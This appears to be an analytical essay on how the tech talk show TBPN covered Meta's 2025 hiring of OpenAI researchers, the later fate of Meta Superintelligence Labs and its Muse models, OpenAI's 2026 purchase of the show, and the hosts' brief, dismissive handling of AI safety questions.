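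Part of this is right. Google gave all its staff raises of at least 10 percent at the start of 2011, and newspapers at the time linked the raises to competition with Facebook. But Hays gave no source for the tens of millions, and Google+ did not launch until June 2011. The precedent is also a weak guide to 2025, because Facebook was then the younger company and did not go public until May 2012. Its recruits were giving up Google's liquid stock to bet on a startup, whereas in 2025 Meta was offering liquid stock. Coogan had noted earlier in the broadcast that startups often hire from older companies but that the reverse is rare.

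The hiring also may not have contributed much to Facebook's later success in advertising. Sheryl Sandberg, the best-known Google executive to work on Facebook's advertising, had joined in 2008. Facebook's audience grew enormously after 2011 and moved to phones, which would have increased advertising revenue even with fewer former Google employees.

### What Brown and Swyx expected

Brown gave the clearest account of what Meta was buying. He said the company already had many talented academic researchers at FAIR, its long-standing laboratory, where friends of his worked much like professors without the teaching. But he said it lacked people who had taken a model from its first training run to a finished product, and Meta's list looked to him like an attempt to hire ten or fifteen of them. He was less sure about the products, since Meta had not had a successful homegrown one for some time.

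Swyx said the researchers he talked to saw the offers as something of a panic move, though he thought the panic was partly justified. Meta's new lab would also need data and infrastructure that OpenAI had spent years building up. He expected OpenAI to cope with the departures because it had many strong people unknown to outsiders. Neither he nor Coogan expected Meta's chatbot to replace ChatGPT on people's phones.

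One guest, Swyx, said Yann LeCun had failed as the leader of Meta's AI work, while the other, Brown, said LeCun had not been involved with Llama at all. Brown was more likely to be right about Llama, because a separate group built it and LeCun later said publicly that the team had "fudged" some of its results. Swyx had called the problem with the results an honest mistake.

### Who stayed and what they built

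Few of the best-known recruits left in the first two months. *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025), a summary of reporting by Hayden Field of The Verge, counted Ethan Knight as the only departure by late August from TBD Lab, the part of MSL building the new models. Two others, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, had reportedly never started there. By then Meta had paused most hiring for the division and split it into four groups.

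In January 2026, Mann and Huang's *Meta Superintelligence Labs* still listed Wang and Friedman as the lab's leaders, with nearly 30 people reporting directly to Wang. At the end of April, in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Gross said that he and Friedman both worked at Meta and that he was responsible for computing strategy there.

LeCun left in November 2025, after Meta asked him to report to Wang, so his departure is linked fairly directly to the hiring. He called Wang "young and inexperienced" and told the Financial Times that nobody tells a researcher like him what to do. The link is weaker for the roughly 600 jobs that Meta cut from FAIR and its AI infrastructure teams in October. Those cuts followed the hiring spree, but also the failure of Llama 4, which might have led to cuts anyway.

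Meta also kept hiring. Zuckerberg reportedly offered about $1 billion for Thinking Machines, and after its founder Mira Murati refused, Meta hired five of its founding members one at a time. Three others returned to OpenAI and one joined xAI, so Meta did not cause all of the startup's losses. Tulloch, the most expensive of the five, waited for Meta to launch its latest Muse models and assistant before leaving in September 2026. Albergotti could not establish why he left. In October, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quoted a Meta spokesperson as saying that another arrangement, with an AI security startup, "didn't work out as planned".

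The new division released its first major model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after Zuckerberg's memo. It is a reasoning model, a type Meta had lacked, and Meta kept it closed at first. Brown had predicted that Meta might keep its best models closed while still releasing others openly, as Google does. In August Meta published a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, for anyone to download, and announced plans to do the same with a version of Muse Spark.

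There were signs that Meta had not caught up with the leaders. In April The Next Web reported that a second model, code-named Avocado, had fallen short of Google's Gemini in some of Meta's internal tests. In August the site reported that Meta was also paying Microsoft hundreds of millions of dollars a year to use AI models through Microsoft's cloud service.

The recruits probably deserve some credit for Muse, since they had built reasoning models before and Meta had not, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. Meta also bought a large stake in Scale AI and spent heavily on computing over the same months, and by 2026 the basic methods for training reasoning models were widely known. Meta's existing staff might have produced a reasoning model by then without the recruits, though perhaps a worse one.

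### The show's verdict a year later

By the summer of 2026 the hosts were much less impressed. In TBPN's *Zuck’s AI Vision, Celebs Are Dating Private Equity Guys* (2026), broadcast on 11 August, they discussed a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg on the future of AI. Hays called Meta's strategy "deeply unfocused" and "deeply mimetic", meaning that it copied other companies. He complained that Meta had released open models, stopped, and then started again. Meta was also working on coding tools, and was rumoured to be planning to sell computing power while signing long contracts to buy more. Hays also said that the model Meta was giving away was not a frontier model (one of the most capable available), and doubted that Meta would have released it if it had expected strong demand. In his memo a little over thirteen months earlier, Zuckerberg had wanted to reach the front of the field "in the next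 year or so".

Coogan was kinder. He cited a SemiAnalysis report from the previous month that argued Meta was getting valuable training data by recording its employees' screens. Hays thought much of that data would be noise. When Hays asked him to make the best case for Meta, Coogan pointed to its billions of users and the many apps where it could offer new AI features. But he worried that the Instagram team and the researchers would compete for the same computers.

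OpenAI, a direct competitor of Meta, had owned TBPN for about four months by then, which is a reason to treat the criticism with some caution. But Hays gave specific examples, and he said he liked Zuckerberg and many people at MSL. He criticized what Meta was doing with its researchers. Brown had already raised doubts about Meta's products on the day Zuckerberg announced the division.

Hays also said he could see why Meta's shareholders were frustrated. In June 2025, Coogan had admired Zuckerberg's freedom to ignore investors who wanted quick profits. That freedom came from his voting control of the company, which now let him keep spending when investors doubted the plan itself.

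## How close was the show to the companies, and what did it say about safety?

On 30 June 2025, just before reading out Mark Chen's memo, Coogan called Chen "a personal friend" and "a great guy" on TBPN. Hays later said he loved talking to Chen. The hosts liked people at OpenAI and also had good contacts at Meta, which was hiring OpenAI's researchers.

### Demonstrations, old ties and sponsors

In the same episode, Coogan and Hays responded to a post that mocked Meta's virtual reality headsets for having "Nintendo Wii graphics". Hays said Meta had given them "a wild demo" of unreleased products at its headquarters, and that it had blown them away. Coogan said nothing in the demo had looked like Wii graphics, but he thought they could discuss it only in the abstract.

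Coogan also had an older tie to OpenAI, since Altman had invested in Soylent. During the broadcast, he mentioned running Soylent while telling a story about product placement in films. But he did not mention Altman's investment, even while discussing why Altman might have publicised the $100 million figure. Many newspapers would expect a reporter to disclose such a link, however old.

The notes for the episode list 13 sponsors, including Ramp, Figma and the betting site Polymarket, but none of the big AI laboratories. By September the list had grown to 21. The new sponsors included Cognition, a startup that had played a part in that summer's contest for staff and had bought what remained of Windsurf in July.

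Guests sometimes became sponsors. The head of Intercom, which makes the customer-service software Fin, appeared on the show before his company began advertising on it. Hays also helped some of the founders he interviewed. He told viewers he had once introduced that day's guest Will O'Brien, an ocean-robotics founder, to about ten investment funds in half an hour.

### Interviews at Meta's headquarters

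On 17 September 2025, TBPN broadcast from Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park during Connect, the company's annual product event. Nine Meta executives appeared on the show, including Zuckerberg and Wang. Coogan and Hays had already had three demonstrations of Meta's devices, the first a few months earlier, and had kept quiet about them under embargo, which Coogan jokingly called "capital J journalism".

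Technology reporters routinely accept embargoes and can still be critical, but Coogan and Hays were promoting the glasses before Zuckerberg had gone on stage. Hays called wearable devices "totally underhyped" and said Meta was delivering science fiction. The next day's episode, TBPN's *Meta Connect Recap, 𝕏 Timeline Reactions* (2025), opened with about 40 minutes on the event.

Wang's interview lasted about seven minutes and was partly about hiring. Coogan asked Wang for his pitch to "some hotshot AI scientist". Wang replied that Meta had everything it needed to achieve superintelligence and that there were "no obstacles". He said his team had about 100 people, while other labs were roughly ten times bigger. Every recruit, he said, had to be among the very best at a rival. When Coogan asked who was fitting in well, Wang said the researchers were "incredibly kind and lovely people".

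Neither host asked what Meta had paid these people or why it had paused most hiring for the division in August. They also did not ask about the recruits who had already left or never started. They could easily have challenged Wang's claim that there were no obstacles, because his lab had not yet released a major model.

Zuckerberg's interview ran for just under 12 minutes and covered glasses, virtual reality and the future of brands. Coogan and Hays didn't ask him about hiring, although he had recruited much of the team himself and they had followed his efforts closely in June and July. The subject does not seem to have been off limits, since Wang had answered questions about recruiting on the same set half an hour earlier, though a product launch is a natural occasion for questions about products. At the end of the interview, they had Zuckerberg hit the show's gong and sign it, and Hays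 said it would go in their "museum of technology business".

### OpenAI buys the show

OpenAI announced on 2 April 2026 that it had bought TBPN. Hays opened that day's broadcast by saying it was "364 days until April Fool's", according to Michigan Public. Fortune (2026) reported that some OpenAI employees had taken the news for a joke. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) said that neither side had disclosed the terms, but Fortune cited a Financial Times report that put the price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars.

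That was a high price for a young talk show. *OpenAI acquires TBPN to control AI industry distribution and messaging* (2026) cites *The Wall Street Journal*'s figures of about $5 million in advertising revenue for 2025 and a pace of more than $30 million for 2026. A price of $200 million, for example, would be 40 times the 2025 revenue but less than seven times the revenue expected for 2026. The show's growth might therefore justify part of the price, but OpenAI also had other uses for the hosts.

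OpenAI (2026) published the message in which Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told staff about the deal. Simo wrote that TBPN would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions, and that the agreement explicitly protected this. But she also praised the team's "comms and marketing instincts" and planned to use them outside the show to help bring OpenAI's products to the public. TBPN would report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.

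Altman wrote on X that he did not expect the hosts to "go any easier on us" (Axios, *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, 2026). He may well have meant it, but while an independence clause can stop an executive from vetoing a guest, it does much less to counter the hosts' own wish to see their employer do well, especially if they help with its marketing after the broadcast.

Coogan and Hays offered OpenAI public relations advice on 30 June 2025, long before it employed them. Coogan told Kylie Robison of WIRED that Chen's memo should have put more emphasis on the company's strengths. He said OpenAI had survived several earlier waves of departures, and people on the street now just said "chat" when asked which AI they used. Hays thought Chen should have rallied staff in the memo instead of pleading with them. Robison agreed that Coogan's approach would have been a good tactic.

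The sale came about nine months after the main coverage of the talent war, so it cannot by itself explain why that coverage was friendly. The friendly relationship more likely helped bring about the sale. In OpenAI's announcement, Hays said that "after getting to know Sam and the OpenAI team," their openness to feedback had stood out.

OpenAI's ownership could still have affected what the hosts said about Meta afterwards. In March 2026, the month before the sale, they rejected rumours that Wang was leaving Meta, and by August Hays was criticising Meta's strategy. This is weak evidence of a change in attitude, because the hosts could reject a rumour about one executive without approving of the company's strategy. Their treatment of OpenAI's own failures would be a better test of the promise of independence.

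### Did access soften the coverage?

PPC Land's *OpenAI buys TBPN, the tech show that never asked hard questions* (2026) argued that TBPN had built its audience on access, affability and "a deliberate avoidance of adversarial journalism". The usual defence is that insiders can explain the industry better than outsiders. Hays made a version of this argument in OpenAI's announcement, saying the show had "a front-row seat" to the whole industry and had been critical of it at times.

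The hosts praised both Altman and Zuckerberg on 30 June. Hays likened Altman to Elon Musk in his ability to create hype and then deliver enough to justify it. Coogan said OpenAI timed its announcements to overshadow Google's, and called this "masterful". Hays urged founders not to let Zuckerberg outwork them that week. Coogan suggested to Will Brown that it might be unwise to bet against either Zuckerberg or Altman.

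Yet in the same broadcast Coogan questioned both the $100 million figure and Altman's motives for citing it, and Hays challenged Altman's assurance about OpenAI's best people.

Coogan's contacts also helped him explain the story. He recalled asking roon, years earlier, whether AI models would become interchangeable, with no company able to stay ahead for long. Roon, who worked at OpenAI, replied that it understood things other companies did not and that this advantage would grow. He had reason to think so, but his answer helps explain the size of Meta's offers.

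On 30 June, the hosts mostly expressed doubts where two accounts conflicted. Coogan and Hays were friendly with both companies and could use each account to challenge the other. At Connect, they interviewed Meta's Wang and Zuckerberg without a competing account to draw on, and raised no doubts of their own. Access seems to have limited what they asked executives in person more than what they said about them in the studio, although one studio episode and two short interviews are a small sample.

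### Safety as a passing remark

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems their developers can no longer control. It mattered to the hiring contest because Meta said it was recruiting people to build superintelligence. On 30 June, Hays joked that Zuckerberg had "poached" the word "superintelligence" but left off the "safe" in Safe Superintelligence, the company Daniel Gross ran. Coogan said this implied "reckless superintelligence", and that he liked it. He then proposed "giga intelligence" as the industry's next buzzword.

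The hosts next came close to the subject of safety when Coogan read a WIRED source's remark that Anthropic was "less of a culture fit at Meta". Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic partly because of their concerns about safety. Coogan attributed the poor fit to the staff's faith in the technology, saying they believed they were "building God" and would not leave to work on better advertisements. Hays replied that $100 million was still $100 million.

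A few minutes later Coogan read out a list of points by Swyx. One was that Meta was ignoring Anthropic and did not care about safety, "if this is true, of course". Coogan called the Anthropic point "very funny" and moved on to another post. AI safety next came up in an advertisement in which Hays declared Fin the official customer-service tool of AI safety because Anthropic used it.

Swyx's point deserved more scrutiny. Meta might have avoided Anthropic's staff simply because they were hard to recruit, which would reveal little about its attitude to safety. Hays later read out names from Zuckerberg's memo, including Joel Pobar, who was joining from Anthropic and had spent eleven years at Meta before that. So Meta had not avoided Anthropic's staff entirely, but neither host connected Pobar's hiring to Swyx's point.

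Several guests mentioned possible harms that day, and the hosts let each of them pass:

- Robison said some of the best researchers expected advanced AI to bring prosperity or "perhaps the end of humanity", and might not want to build it for Zuckerberg. Hays's next question was about Gross.
- Brown recalled that older users of Meta's AI app had been revealing personal information without realising it. Hays wondered why Meta had not tried to create a viral image style.
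- Tom Lee, the chairman of a company that was buying the cryptocurrency Ethereum, warned that AI might turn malevolent and would inevitably lead to a catastrophe. Coogan said "Interesting", and Hays asked about trading shares in private companies as crypto tokens.

Lee's warning was weak. He based it on the financial crises that had followed credit cards and mortgage securities, and he suggested blockchains, including Ethereum, as part of the answer. The hosts could have challenged his reasoning or his interest in the solution. Hays raised a more plausible harm when he quoted an earlier guest, the hacker George Hotz, who had compared future AI to five CIA agents following a person around and persuading them to buy things. Hays offered this as a dark reason for optimism about Meta's advertising business.

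At Connect, Coogan raised safety only in passing, when he asked Wang how he was thinking about "research, safety, product". Hays added a point about Meta's enormous audience before Wang could answer. Wang then said he had split his team into infrastructure, research and product. He did not mention safety, which may have been part of one of those groups, and neither host asked who was responsible for it.

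Zuckerberg told the hosts that he wanted an AI assistant to run on Meta's glasses all day and know about the wearer's conversations. Hays suggested that it could supply a word the wearer had forgotten. Neither host asked Zuckerberg about the privacy of the people wearers would be talking to, although Coogan had earlier in the broadcast discussed the anger at a startup whose camera glasses let wearers turn off the recording light.

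The hosts' view of AI progress may explain some of this. On 30 June Coogan gave Yann LeCun credit for his caution because "we're not feeling a fast takeoff right now" (a fast takeoff is a sudden leap in AI's abilities). He made a similar point in September, citing the investors David Sacks and Bill Gurley. Someone who expects gradual progress and regards "superintelligence" largely as a buzzword has less reason to ask about catastrophes. That view is also a reason to be sceptical when Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, says that nothing stands between the company and superintelligence, but Coogan responded by asking him what he was looking for in his team.
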